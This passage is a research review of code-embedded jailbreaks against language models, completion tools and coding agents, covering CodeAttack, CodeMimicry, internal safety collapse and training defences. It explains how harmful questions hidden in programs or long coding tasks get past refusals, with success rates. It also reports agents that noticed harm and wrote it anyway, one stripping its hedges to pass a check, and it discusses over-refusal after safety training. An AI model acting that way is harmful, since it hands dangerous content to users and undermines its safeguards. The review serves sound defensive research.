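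The format alone probably changes the activations. Chen and colleagues used harmless programming tasks to find a direction that separates requests for code from requests for an explanation or review. In all five models they studied, an instruction to return only code was enough to move the hidden state far in this direction. Rewriting requests for malicious software as engineering specifications also moved the hidden state in this direction and nearly eliminated refusals, though the researchers did not establish that the shift caused the drop in refusals. Testing harmless versions of the CodeAttack prompts in the same format would show how much of the low harmfulness score comes from the format.

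### Whether harmfulness probes carry over to code

Researchers also test whether a model recognizes harm by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. Probes often look very accurate. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) trained a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless prompts, some of them disguised. The network scored 0.98 out of 1, but its training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

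Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes can perform far worse on unfamiliar datasets. One of their probes for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5 percent accurate on prompts like those in its training data, but it caught only 41.7 percent of AdvBench questions and 29 percent of HarmBench questions, even though both sets consist of plainly worded English requests.

To find out what such probes had learned, the researchers replaced the subjects of harmful questions with harmless ones, keeping the grammar the same. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained partly on the original AdvBench questions correctly classified only about 21 percent of these harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, its accuracy rose to 96 percent. The probe had evidently learned more about the phrasing of harmful questions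 in its training data than about their subjects.

A probe like this might well miss a question that CodeAttack has split into a stack, because the original phrasing is gone. Such a miss would be weak evidence about whether the model had understood the question. Training the probe on harmful programs might help, but if the harmless examples were all chat messages, the probe could learn to detect code instead of harm. None of these studies reports a test on both harmful and harmless programs of the same design.

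False alarms would also be a problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model still worked on later models built from it, but flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the figure was 40 to 80 percent. Their example of such a prompt is an ordinary programming question about how to kill a Python process.

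## Code-completion tools and coding agents

In most studies so far, researchers sent a complete prompt directly to a chat model. Programmers often use the same kinds of model through an editor, which assembles the prompt for them. A completion tool suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types. A coding agent can also edit files, run the program and respond to errors. Both are used mainly to complete programs, so they are an obvious place to look for the weakness that CodeAttack exposed.

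### How a completion tool differs from a chat model

GitHub Copilot, the best-known completion tool, builds its prompt mainly from the code around the programmer's cursor. It may add material from neighbouring files, file paths and the web addresses of code repositories, according to *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, by GitHub vice president Salva. GitHub's *Application card* for these inline suggestions also mentions snippets from other open tabs. The programmer doesn't have to write a request, and a question could reach the model from a file name or a second file instead of the file on screen.

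A completion tool's output also differs from a chat model's, because it has to return edits to the code and can't hold a conversation. GitHub intends Copilot's suggestions to be code or code-related, not natural language. That rule is hard to apply because ordinary programs contain a lot of English. Copilot may suggest comments, for example, and a list of strings containing a bread recipe is valid code. Refusals fit this format less well than they fit chat, because a completion tool can't reply with an explanation. It can only suggest nothing or insert a refusal message into the program.

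Suggestions also have to arrive quickly, or the programmer will have typed the line already. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves little time for safety checks. Still, Salva describes a Copilot server that screens each prompt for toxic language, irrelevant questions and attempts to manipulate the model, then checks the response for toxic language and relevance.

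GitHub also counts human oversight as a safeguard, since nothing enters the program until the programmer accepts it. This helps against buggy or insecure code, but not against a user who wants the answer to a harmful question, because that user can read the suggestion without accepting it.

### The 2024 tests of Copilot and Amazon Q

Cheng and colleagues tested Copilot and its competitor Amazon Q with 80 harmful questions, running five trials per question and using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Their simplest design for hiding a question in code stored it as readable text in a short program. This design succeeded 99.4 percent of the time on Copilot and 46.3 percent on Amazon Q, compared with CodeAttack's 40.0 percent on Copilot and 1.3 percent on Amazon Q.

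CodeAttack was built for chat models, and the researchers had to adapt it to run in a completion tool, which may account for some of the gap. They also reasoned that the models behind completion tools were weaker than the best chat models of the time, so a short program with a readable question worked better on them than one that made them reconstruct the question first.

This fits what Ren and colleagues saw in the weaker chat models, which often misread questions stored in a stack but readily answered questions written as whole sentences. If this explanation is right, Copilot's 40 percent reflects its reading ability more than its safeguards, and a developer who tested the tool only with CodeAttack would have thought it much safer than it was. Amazon Q's result is harder to interpret, because it may have refused more or its model may have been worse at following even the simple program.

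In the same study, Cheng and colleagues also got Copilot to reveal 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses associated with GitHub usernames. One of the output checks Salva describes cuts off responses that contain email addresses, IP addresses or login credentials, but he doesn't list physical addresses. His account is undated, so it's unclear whether the check was already running when the researchers extracted the data.

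The paper came out in August 2024, and the tools' models and filters have changed since. Its figures describe two products of that year.

### What the vendors have said

Neither GitHub nor Amazon appears to have replied publicly to the paper, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current inline completion. GitHub says in its general documentation that it tests inline suggestions for jailbreaks, repeats adversarial tests when the underlying model changes, and instructs the model to refuse requests that may breach its content policies. These measures are sensible, but the documentation gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much they help.

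GitHub has been clearer about which reports it regards as security flaws. The rules of its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws, exclude Copilot chat conversations that are "off topic and not programming-related". The company took the same position when Apex, a security firm, reported a way to jailbreak Copilot that Apex considered a vulnerability. GitHub called the results "off-topic chat responses" in its reply to the news site Dark Reading, as quoted by CISO2CISO, but said it was still improving its protections against harmful output.

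This is a reasonable limit for a bug bounty, since an attacker who gets a harmful answer from Copilot hasn't broken into anyone's account or repository. But it gives researchers less reason to report these failures to GitHub, and may partly explain why there is so little public record of whether particular attacks still work.

### A later test of Copilot's chat agent

*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests another part of Copilot, the chat agent, which works on a programming task over many turns. Kumar and Maple ran the test between April and June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two of Google's (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). They gave each model 204 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and Hammurabi's Code (a set of harmful programming tasks), for a total of 816 model-request pairs.

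The models gave harmful answers in 8 of the 816 cases when asked directly. The number was the same when the agent read the request from a file and when the researchers asked for the answer as part of a single code edit. When the researchers spread the work over a longer programming task, all 816 answers were harmful. Two expert raters confirmed each one, and they counted an answer as harmful only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked.

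The most useful results in the study come from the file and single-edit conditions. These models could recognize a harmful request in a file or a piece of code and still refuse it, which many of the 2023 models in the CodeAttack study could not do reliably. Moving a request out of the chat box in either of these two ways is therefore no longer enough to avoid a refusal. But neither condition copies CodeAttack's template, so the results don't show how these models would handle a question scattered through a program.

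It is less clear why the long task worked. It had more turns and more code than the single edit, began with harmless work, and appeared to have a professional reason for the content. Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow causes the failure. The workflow as a whole evidently does, but because the study changed all these features together, any one of them could be responsible for most of the failure.

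A result of 816 out of 816 is also less precise than it sounds. The agent usually wrote its answers in small batches within a continuing session, and a model that has just written one batch is likely to write the next, so the answers are far from independent. Because the raters gave every answer the same label, their perfect agreement can't show how reliably they would have spotted a failed attempt. The method clearly worked on these four models, but the result doesn't establish a failure rate of almost exactly 100 percent for long tasks in general.

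All 8 successes in each of the simpler conditions came from Hammurabi's Code. That agrees with earlier evidence that models refuse requests for malicious programs less often than requests for harmful prose. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* warns that a test set containing both kinds of request measures two different behaviours, and that its overall rate depends on the proportion of each. Here the proportions hardly matter, because the rates were close to 0 and 100 percent on every set.

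### Programs that need harmful data to finish

*Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, by Yutao Wu and colleagues, studies what happens when a program seems to require harmful content. The researchers start with a harmless example, an incomplete program containing a list of names in which some are replaced by question marks. An older chatbot asked the user what to do about the gaps. A newer one filled them in but waited for further instructions. The same newer model, working as a coding agent, ran the program, read the error message, worked out which names were missing, filled them in and reran the program until it passed.

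In the experiments, a program cannot finish until someone supplies sensitive text or data, and an automatic check rejects entries that don't meet its requirements. The user may ask only for the files to be read and the task completed.

Wu and colleagues define internal safety collapse as a model refusing to produce some sensitive content when a user asks for it directly, but producing it while working on a program, after inferring from the code and the results of running it that the task needs this content. They attribute this to "task pressure", which is similar to the pull towards completion that Ren's group proposed, except that an agent can also see whether its program has passed.

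They built 53 such tasks in eight fields, from chemistry to media research, but measured success rates on only three, all of which call for ordinary text. For these they used 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, another public test set, and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. In the single-prompt version, the model saw all the files and an error message at once, and nothing ran. In the agent version, it could run the program and revise its work. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks, with two of the older attacks for comparison.

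| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 69.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.0 | 51.7 | 96.7 | 74.3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 51.1 | 91.5 | 83.2 |

The single-prompt version averaged 92 percent, against 51 percent for CodeChameleon, the best of the 14 earlier attacks in the comparison. The 51 percent appears to be an average across three ways of scrambling the question, so an attacker who knew which worked best on each model might have done better. Knowing this could hardly close the gap on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where CodeChameleon reached only 12.3 percent.

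These are four of the leading models of late 2025, and CodeAttack barely worked on any of them. But the results in the other columns show that safety training had not caught up with questions inside programs.

### Single prompts and agents

In the paper's tests, agents on average gave harmful answers less often than the same models did with a single prompt. With agents, the rate fell from 96.7 to 74.3 percent for Grok 4.1 and from 94.0 to 77.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. It rose from 87.7 to 91.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hardly changed for GPT-5.2.

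Wu and colleagues suggest that a single prompt shows the harmful requirement immediately, which gives the model a chance to refuse, whereas an agent discovers it gradually by reading files and errors, and then acts on its own conclusion. This would explain the rise in harmful answers on Claude, but that rise was only 12 answers out of 300 and could be chance. The explanation doesn't fit the larger changes, on Grok and Gemini, where harmful answers fell.

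Another possible explanation for the drops is that an agent has more to do. It must find the files, edit them correctly and run the program, and it can fail at any of these steps without refusing. The researchers sorted 600 responses from each model by type and found that Gemini 3 Pro often explained how to complete the data file without completing it. They suspect it was avoiding the harmful part without openly refusing, but it may simply have done the task badly. They don't report how often each agent failed for lack of ability, so we can't conclude from the 74.3 percent for Grok that it was more cautious.

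Most of the effect evidently does not depend on running the program, since the single-prompt version, in which nothing ran, had the highest average. The files and the error message do seem to matter. In 100 cases where the attack had worked, the researchers asked directly for a dataset for the same task, without the files or the error, and the model refused 74 times. The other 26 cases appear not to meet the first condition of the definition, that the model refuses when asked directly. A plain harmful question might have brought more refusals than a request for a dataset, but some of the 92 percent may be content the model would have supplied anyway.

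### Models that notice the harm and continue

Hidden intent can't be the whole explanation, because some models identified the content as harmful and wrote it anyway. Wu and colleagues found cases of this in the reasoning of a model that displays it, where the model continued because the program's check required the content. Their published example comes from MiMo-7B-RL, a small open model that is not among the four in the table. It is an assumption that Claude or Grok reasons the same way.

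In one suggestive excerpt, a GPT-5.2 agent's first attempt at a harmful entry contained disclaimers and counterarguments. After the check rejected the entry, the agent attributed the rejection to its hedging and took the hedges out. In a separate test, giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason before answering lowered its failure rate only from 97 to 89 percent, and the reasoning was mostly about how to finish the task.

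The check is the important difference from CodeAttack. A model that recognizes a harmful question in CodeAttack's template can fill the list with something harmless and still complete the program. One model in this study tried this with a chocolate chip cookie recipe, but a check that tests the content will reject such a substitute. When harmless substitutes failed, the models usually abandoned them and either wrote the harmful content, gave instructions without doing the work, or refused outright, though full refusals were rare.

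This partly fills a gap in the completion explanation, which explains why a model doesn't refuse, but not why it writes harmful content when harmless content would also complete the task. It fills the gap only in part because, although a harmless substitute would be rejected here, nothing rejects one in CodeAttack itself, so the harmful answers there remain unexplained.

### Ability and examples

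Older models were much worse at completing these tasks, and mostly not because they refused. Wu and colleagues tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0, 1, 5 or 10 completed examples in the prompt. Qwen 2.5-14B supplied harmful content 22 percent of the time without an example and 96 percent of the time with one. Qwen 3-14B, from the next generation, started at 80 percent and also reached 96 percent. Examples made little difference to the three leading models in the test, which already supplied harmful content at least 90 percent of the time without them.

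The researchers conclude that a model may fail to produce harmful content because it can't follow the task. Some of the smaller Qwen models failed without refusing, which supports this conclusion. When given no examples, they wrote setup instructions, criticized the code, or filled the gaps with descriptions of answers instead of answers.

But the examples contained harmful text as well as showing how to fill in the file. A harmful answer in the prompt may make a model more likely to write another, however well it understands the task. The paper acknowledges that the test can't separate the two effects. A test using examples of the same file with harmless entries could separate them. If Qwen 2.5-14B still rose to about 96 percent, understanding the task would be the better explanation. The test also counted any harmful entry, not just those with the top score, so its percentages aren't strictly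 comparable with the ones in the table.

Even with that doubt, the pattern suggests that better models won't solve the problem. The older models were safer only because they handled the task too poorly to be dangerous. Cheng's group found something similar in completion tools, where the attack that worked was the one a weak model could follow.

### How far the results apply

Wu and colleagues state that they designed the tasks to bring out this failure and that the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least one of five test models refused a direct request for the harmful content but produced it within five attempts at the task. Because of this selection, a 92 percent failure rate on these tasks doesn't measure how likely an ordinary programmer is to encounter the failure.

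They also report that every model they evaluated failed on at least one configuration. With 53 tasks available, even a model with an independent 5 percent chance of failing each task would fail at least one 93 percent of the time. The project's public collection now has cases from 62 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but individual cases show only that a failure is possible.

Some of the answers may not be failures. Developers of content filters need examples of harmful text, and the researchers accept that the line between legitimate and harmful use depends on context. An insulting comment written to test a filter does little damage, but detailed instructions for a crime are as usable in a test file as in a chat, so the professional setting excuses them much less. A single success rate over 100 mixed questions does not distinguish between these cases.

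### A stored question or an inferred need

As defined, internal safety collapse sounds like a different problem from CodeAttack, in which an attacker stores a harmful question in the program. In internal safety collapse, nobody asks a harmful question, but the model infers that the program needs harmful content.

In the runs they measured to compare their method with earlier attacks, Wu and colleagues put each harmful question in the data file in plain English and left its answer field empty. The model had to infer that a harmful answer was required, but not what the question was. These runs are much closer to CodeAttack than the definition suggests, because both give the model a question stored as data and an empty place for the answer.

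The researchers also tested files that contain no question, where the models choose their own topics, and the models almost never refused. But a model can choose a mild topic, and the researchers point out that these runs provide little evidence of how it would handle a particular harmful request. The 92 percent figure therefore applies to stored questions, and the evidence is weaker for cases where the model must infer the whole request.

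The two attacks still seem to depend on different weaknesses. CodeAttack did best on GPT-4 and Claude-2 when it broke the question up, whereas here the question stays readable. With the question unaltered, the attack succeeded on GPT-5.2 between 82 and 91 percent of the time, depending on which of the three tasks was used. When the researchers combined their tasks with four older ways of disguising a question, the rates were 99, 82, 78 and 48 percent, so only one of the four raised the success rate above that range. If distance from ordinary language were the main cause, reversing or encoding the question should have raised the rate.

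Whether the task had a believable use for the content made a much larger difference. GPT-5.2 failed 97 percent of the time when the program had a genuine need for harmful text, 43 percent when the task used an invented software library, and 23 percent when the task had no reason to involve such text. The model seems to respond to whether the request makes sense as work, since all three tasks had a gap to fill and a general tendency to complete programs would have produced similar rates.

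DeepSeek-V3.2's rates varied less across the three conditions, at 98, 94 and 73 percent. Its middle condition used a different task from GPT-5.2's, so the two models' middle rates aren't comparable. GPT-5.2's drop from 97 to 23 percent is large enough to matter on its own, but it comes from one model and one example of each kind of task.

The failures probably overlap, since in both a model writes as program data what it would refuse to say in a conversation. CodeAttack can succeed because the model doesn't recognize the question, so a model that learns to recognize questions in code will resist it better. Better recognition alone wouldn't stop the tasks built by Wu's group, which can succeed even after the model has recognized the harm, because the program supplies a reason to continue and rejects harmless completions.

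## Training models to refuse inside code

If models answer harmful questions in programs because their safety training contains few programs, the obvious fix is to add more. The few published tests suggest that this helps, but less than one might hope. Some methods that use no such examples have done better, but researchers have rarely checked how they affect harmless programming tasks.

### What a safety example in code contains

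An ordinary safety training example pairs a harmful question with a refusal. In the code version, the question is inside an unfinished program, and the reply declines to complete it. The developer has to decide what form the refusal takes. A chat model can refuse in prose, but a completion tool that returns only code has to refuse another way, such as with a comment or harmless code.

A model trained only on examples like these can lower its training error by refusing every program with a question in a list, including harmless ones. So each harmful program needs a harmless counterpart with the same layout, such as the bread program paired with a completed list of baking steps. The two examples then differ only in the question, so the model has to use the question to tell them apart. The harmless examples should also include code that only sounds alarming, since programmers routinely kill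 processes and execute commands.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, built a chat dataset on the same principle. The dataset has 22,763 disguised harmful requests and 29,072 harmless requests that imitate the disguises, along with undisguised requests of both kinds.

A model can seem repaired for the wrong reasons, so a claim of repair needs three tests:

- New questions: the model refuses harmful questions that were not in its training, in a program design that was.
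- New designs: it also refuses when the program hides the question in a way that training did not cover.
- Harmless programs: it still completes ordinary unfinished programs, including ones laid out like an attack.

A model that had memorized its training questions would fail on new questions. A model that had learned to recognize a particular template would pass on new questions in that template but fail on new templates. A model that refused to complete any program would score perfectly on both tests but be useless to a programmer, and only testing it on harmless programs would reveal this.

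An attacker would probably try new designs next, and resistance to one design is weak evidence of resistance to another. GPT-5-chat, for example, resisted CodeAttack but not CodeChameleon.

### A direct test with CodeMimicry prompts

Liang and colleagues tried training Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful questions inside code. They generated ten CodeMimicry prompts for each of 50 AdvBench questions, then fine-tuned the model on these 500 prompts and 100 harmless code samples. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. After the training, CodeMimicry succeeded on 62 percent of 50 other AdvBench questions, down from 90 percent before.

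That is a drop from 45 of the 50 questions to 31. The Wilson intervals for the two results, 79 to 96 percent and 48 to 74 percent, don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The training's benefit may also be larger than it looks. CodeMimicry's main experiments allowed five tries per question, and Liang's group say they kept the same attack settings here. If the tries were independent and all questions equally hard, success rates of 90 and 62 percent over five tries would correspond to about 37 and 18 percent per try. The training would then have roughly halved the chance that any one program works. Real tries aren't independent, since the attack is adjusted after each failure, but allowing several tries still hides some of the benefit.

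The experiment tests the fine-tuned model only on new questions. Even that test may be a little easy, because AdvBench is repetitive and some of the unseen questions may closely resemble the training ones. Liang and colleagues didn't try CodeAttack, CodeChameleon or any other design on the model. They also didn't measure whether it still completed harmless programs, which matters because the training data had five harmful prompts for every harmless sample.

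The training had a surprisingly small effect. Every CodeMimicry prompt contains the same English request to complete the code, so a model could learn to refuse whenever that request appears. This shortcut would have pushed the success rate close to zero in this test while protecting against almost nothing else. The training may have been too light to teach even the shortcut, or the harmless samples may have contained the same request and kept the model from learning it. The paper doesn't explain the result or describe the replies that the model learned to give. The training also used only 50 distinct questions. A larger and more varied set might do better, so the 62 percent is weak evidence of what this kind of training could achieve.

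### Lessons from training against malicious programs

There is more evidence on requests for malicious programs, a related problem. These results don't necessarily apply to harmful prose inside programs, but both problems depend on whether a model that learns to refuse requests in one form also refuses them in another.

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on about 10,000 prompts that seek malicious code. Some prompts make the request in one message, often in disguise, and others spread it over several innocent-looking turns. The researchers kept one of their thirteen categories, logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a condition before it acts), out of the training data. They report rejection rates, so higher numbers are better.

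| Model | Categories in training, before → after (%) | Logic bombs, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 → 88.5 | 38 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43 → 62.5 | 26 → 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.5 → 52 | 9 → 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 → 55 | 16 → 47 |

The gains on logic bombs were nearly as large as those on familiar categories, and slightly larger on two of these models. The training also helped on prompts that other teams wrote. On RMCBench, a public set of requests for malicious code, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rejection rate rose from 66.4 to 90.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 12.9 to 39.5 percent.

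This is encouraging for code-embedded requests because it shows that safety training in a programming context can generalize to topics and wording it didn't include. But every prompt in these tests is a request for malicious software. A model that has learned to recognize a ransomware request spread over five messages may not recognize a question about forgery stored in a queue.

The experiments in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) are more directly relevant to what the training examples should contain. Some services can restrict a model's output to valid code, which prevents syntax errors. This restriction also prevents the model from refusing in English, so a model that has learned to refuse only in English has no safe response available.

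Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train the model. For each of 2,000 requests for malicious code, they ranked a refusal in prose above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. The harmless code consisted of unrelated snippets drawn at random from a public dataset. They paired each request with five different snippets so that the model wouldn't learn a single stock reply that an attacker could easily exclude.

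For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same requests but ranked only prose refusals above harmful code. The table gives average attack success rates on two benchmarks, first when the model could reply in prose and then when it had to write code.

| Model | Before training (%) | Refusals only (%) | Refusals and harmless code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4 / 83.1 | 5.4 / 77.4 | 2.1 / 5.6 |
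| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 / 84.3 | 34.3 / 45.5 | 22.6 / 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.5 / 66.7 | 9.5 / 46.6 | 4.8 / 7.9 |

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on refusals alone made it look safe in conversation but left it almost as unsafe as before when it had to write code. The same training partly carried over to code in the other two models. Adding harmless code as an acceptable reply brought attack success rates below 8 percent on all three models under the restriction. When an attacker spent ten rounds adjusting the restriction to exclude whatever harmless code the model produced, no success rate exceeded 13 percent.

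CodeAttack doesn't restrict the output this way, so a chat model can still refuse in prose, but a completion tool often can't. Safety examples in code should therefore probably show the model both how to finish the program safely and how to decline. None of these researchers tested that on questions hidden in programs.

Training that weakens a model's refusals seems to transfer between prose and code more readily than training that repairs them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three sets of 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Two sets covered malicious code and cyberattacks, and the third covered harmful requests in general. All three weakened the model's refusals of malicious code, and the general set weakened them most. After that training,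 harmful requests succeeded between 92 and 98 percent of the time on three malicious-code benchmarks.

This result comes from one model and one general dataset, whose answers may have been more bluntly compliant than those in the other two datasets, so it doesn't prove that general data is always worse. But it shows that a company can't protect a coding model by checking customers' data for harmful code, because prose alone can do the harm. Perhaps refusals in every format depend on something shared that any training on compliant answers can weaken, while refusing inside code also requires abilities that prose examples don't teach.

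Tian and colleagues' defence adds two objectives to every step of a customer's fine-tuning. On eight fixed harmful questions, one objective keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply close to their original values, and the other trains the model on a complete refusal. Across five models and three benchmarks, this lowered the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 95 to 23 percent. The method preserves a model's existing refusals, so it wouldn't close a gap that existed before fine-tuning, as the gap for code-embedded requests apparently did.

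### Teaching a refusal at any point in the answer

Another approach leaves the prompts unchanged and changes where in a reply the model learns to refuse. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 478 of 480 refusals started within the first five tokens. This agrees with the finding by Qi's group that safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply.

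The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, decoupled refusal training, needs a harmful question q, a harmful answer r̂ and a safe reply r. For one such example, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})$$

The first term trains the model to continue with the safe reply after a piece of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point k. The sum trains the model to make "sorry" the next word at every position in the harmful answer. If baking bread were a forbidden topic and the harmful answer began "Mix the flour with water", the model would learn to say "sorry" at the start, after "Mix", after "Mix the", and so on to the end. It never learns to write the harmful answer, because the loss doesn't reward those tokens.

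To train the models to refuse, the researchers used 3,000 harmful instructions, mixed with 60,000 ordinary ones to keep the models helpful. They then ran CodeAttack with 200 questions from two other collections and judged the answers by hand.

| Model | Comparison model (%) | With decoupled refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 86 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67 | 32 |

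The researchers gave the comparison models for Llama-3-70B and Mixtral standard safety training, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct is Meta's own chat model. The improvements are large, even though the harmful training examples were ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. CodeAttack was new to these models, so the results show that the method works against an unfamiliar code design, which the CodeMimicry experiment did not test. They cover only one such design, however, and it is not known whether the method would also work against CodeChameleon or a program rewritten after each failure.

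In an ablation on Llama-3-70B, CodeAttack succeeded 86 percent of the time after standard training and 88 percent after training on harmful openings alone, the first term of the formula. Training on "sorry" at every position lowered the rate to 28 percent, and combining the two methods lowered it to 21.5 percent. Training on harmful openings alone was effective against a simpler attack in which the model continues a harmful text, reducing that attack's success rate from 95 to 25 percent.

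Showing a model that refusals can come late isn't enough to make it resist CodeAttack. The openings method does this once per example, at a random position, while the full method does it at every position in the answer. Yuan and colleagues think CodeAttack needs the heavier training because its format is so unfamiliar. Two further comparisons support them. Direct preference optimization, using the same safe and harmful replies, didn't improve resistance to CodeAttack. None of the other training methods they tried, including recovery examples like those Qi's group proposed, got the attack's success rate below 73 percent.

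These results are also evidence about why completion weakens refusals. If a model could not recognize harm in program data at all, practice at stopping late would help little. The improvement suggests that once harmful content starts to appear in a reply, the model can often recognize enough of it to stop, if it has been trained to stop there. But the training's effect on harmless requests shows that at least part of the improvement came from the model saying "sorry" more readily everywhere.

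An apology doesn't guarantee a refusal. Tian and colleagues examined a model after harmful fine-tuning and found 32 requests where its probability of opening with a refusal was at least 90 percent. It still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Yuan's group tested for similar behavior by forcing replies to begin with an apology followed by a promise to answer. Their model stayed safe on every question they tested, although they don't claim that the method rules out such attacks.

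### Training activations and reasoning

Liang and colleagues also tested four existing defences against CodeMimicry. Two of them, circuit breakers and representation bending, train a model through its internal activations instead of the words of its replies.

Circuit-breaker training pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, so that the model can't easily continue a harmful answer. A second objective keeps its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Representation bending also moves activations on unsafe text away from their original values and preserves those on safe text, using a loss based on steering a model by adding or subtracting directions. Neither method is limited to the refusal direction, and neither requires knowing how a prompt disguises its question.

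On Llama-3-8B, CodeMimicry's success rate fell from 90 to 8 percent with circuit breakers and to 38 percent with representation bending. In plots of the hidden states, prompts that used to succeed had moved closer to those the model refused.

Circuit breakers thus did far better than fine-tuning on 500 of the attack's own prompts, which left the attack's success rate at 62 percent. This is probably because they act on the harmful content of an answer, which is much the same in a program as in a paragraph. But the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training data, so it can't show that training on code examples is less effective. Disrupting a model's activations can also produce broken text, which counts as a failed attack even though the model didn't refuse. If the method mistakes a harmless program for a harmful one, garbled code may be worse for the user than a refusal.

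The other two defences are for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. SafeChain fine-tunes such a model on examples that contain both safe reasoning and a safe answer. Safepath is a lighter method that trains the model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with a short fixed phrase about safety, and leaves the rest unconstrained. Liang's group tested both defences on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The tests included two attacks that reword questions in ordinary language.

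| Training | CodeMimicry (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 90 | 82 |
| SafeChain | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Safepath | 42 | 4 | 8 |

SafeChain made no real difference to CodeMimicry, since the success rates of 92 and 94 percent differ by only one question out of 50. Safepath helped a good deal. Before the training, the three attacks had success rates within 10 points of one another. Afterwards, the attacks in ordinary language hardly worked, but the code attack still succeeded on two questions in five. Safety training can therefore leave the same gap between prose and code that it was meant to close, and a developer who tested Safepath only on attacks in prose would have missed it.

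Answer-Then-Check, the method that Cao and colleagues built their dataset for, trains a model to write a hidden summary of the answer it would give, check that summary against a set of safety policies, and only then answer the user or refuse. Deliberative alignment, an earlier method from OpenAI, also trains a model to reason about safety policies before it responds, but without drafting an answer first. Cao and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can disguise a question so well that a model fails to recognize the harm by reasoning about the question, whereas the draft answer reveals it.

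That argument applies well to requests embedded in code. A summary turns a program's contents back into prose, and most models in the study by Ren's group were better at spotting harm in extracted text than in complete programs.

The disguised requests in Answer-Then-Check's training data come from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and from three attacks that mainly reword or frame a question in ordinary language. The habit of checking would therefore have to carry over to programs, and Safepath's results show that a safety habit in reasoning may carry over only partly. Reasoning is also not always enough, since giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason only slightly lowered its failure rate on programs that required harmful content. Unlike ordinary reasoning, though, Answer-Then-Check makes the final decision depend on an explicit verdict about safety.

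### False refusals and lost coding ability

Any of these methods could lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse too much or program badly. The studies varied in how thoroughly they measured these problems.

| Training | False refusals | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on CodeMimicry prompts | Not measured | Not measured |
| Circuit breakers, representation bending, SafeChain and Safepath, as tested by Liang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured |
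| Decoupled refusal training | 18.8 → 64.0%; 18.0% with borderline examples | Not measured |
| Preference for harmless code | Not measured | Between 6.8 points lower and 2.2 higher |
| Fine-tuning on *MoCHA* | None in the main results | Between 3.9 points lower and 3.3 higher |
| The defence by Tian and colleagues | 2.7% | 10.2 points higher than with undefended harmful fine-tuning |

The false-refusal rates come from XSTest, a collection of requests that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. Decoupled refusal training made Llama-3-70B refuse nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones. Yuan and colleagues then added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, which brought the rate back to 18 percent. This made the model moderately less safe, with the average success rate over their six attacks rising from 8.8 to 13.2 percent.

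This is good evidence that harmless examples belong in the training data, and only 200 were needed. But those 200 came from the same collection as the test, so the result shows that the model learned to accept new questions of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence about borderline requests that look different. Yuan's group reports that mathematics, general knowledge and general helpfulness mostly held up, but it reports no programming test. That test would be the most useful addition, because the method teaches a model to break off in the middle of an answer.

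The 2.7 percent figure is low, but it includes only full refusals. Tian and colleagues report partial refusals separately. They measured the gain in coding ability against a model that harmful fine-tuning had already damaged, so it doesn't mean that the defence improves an undamaged model.

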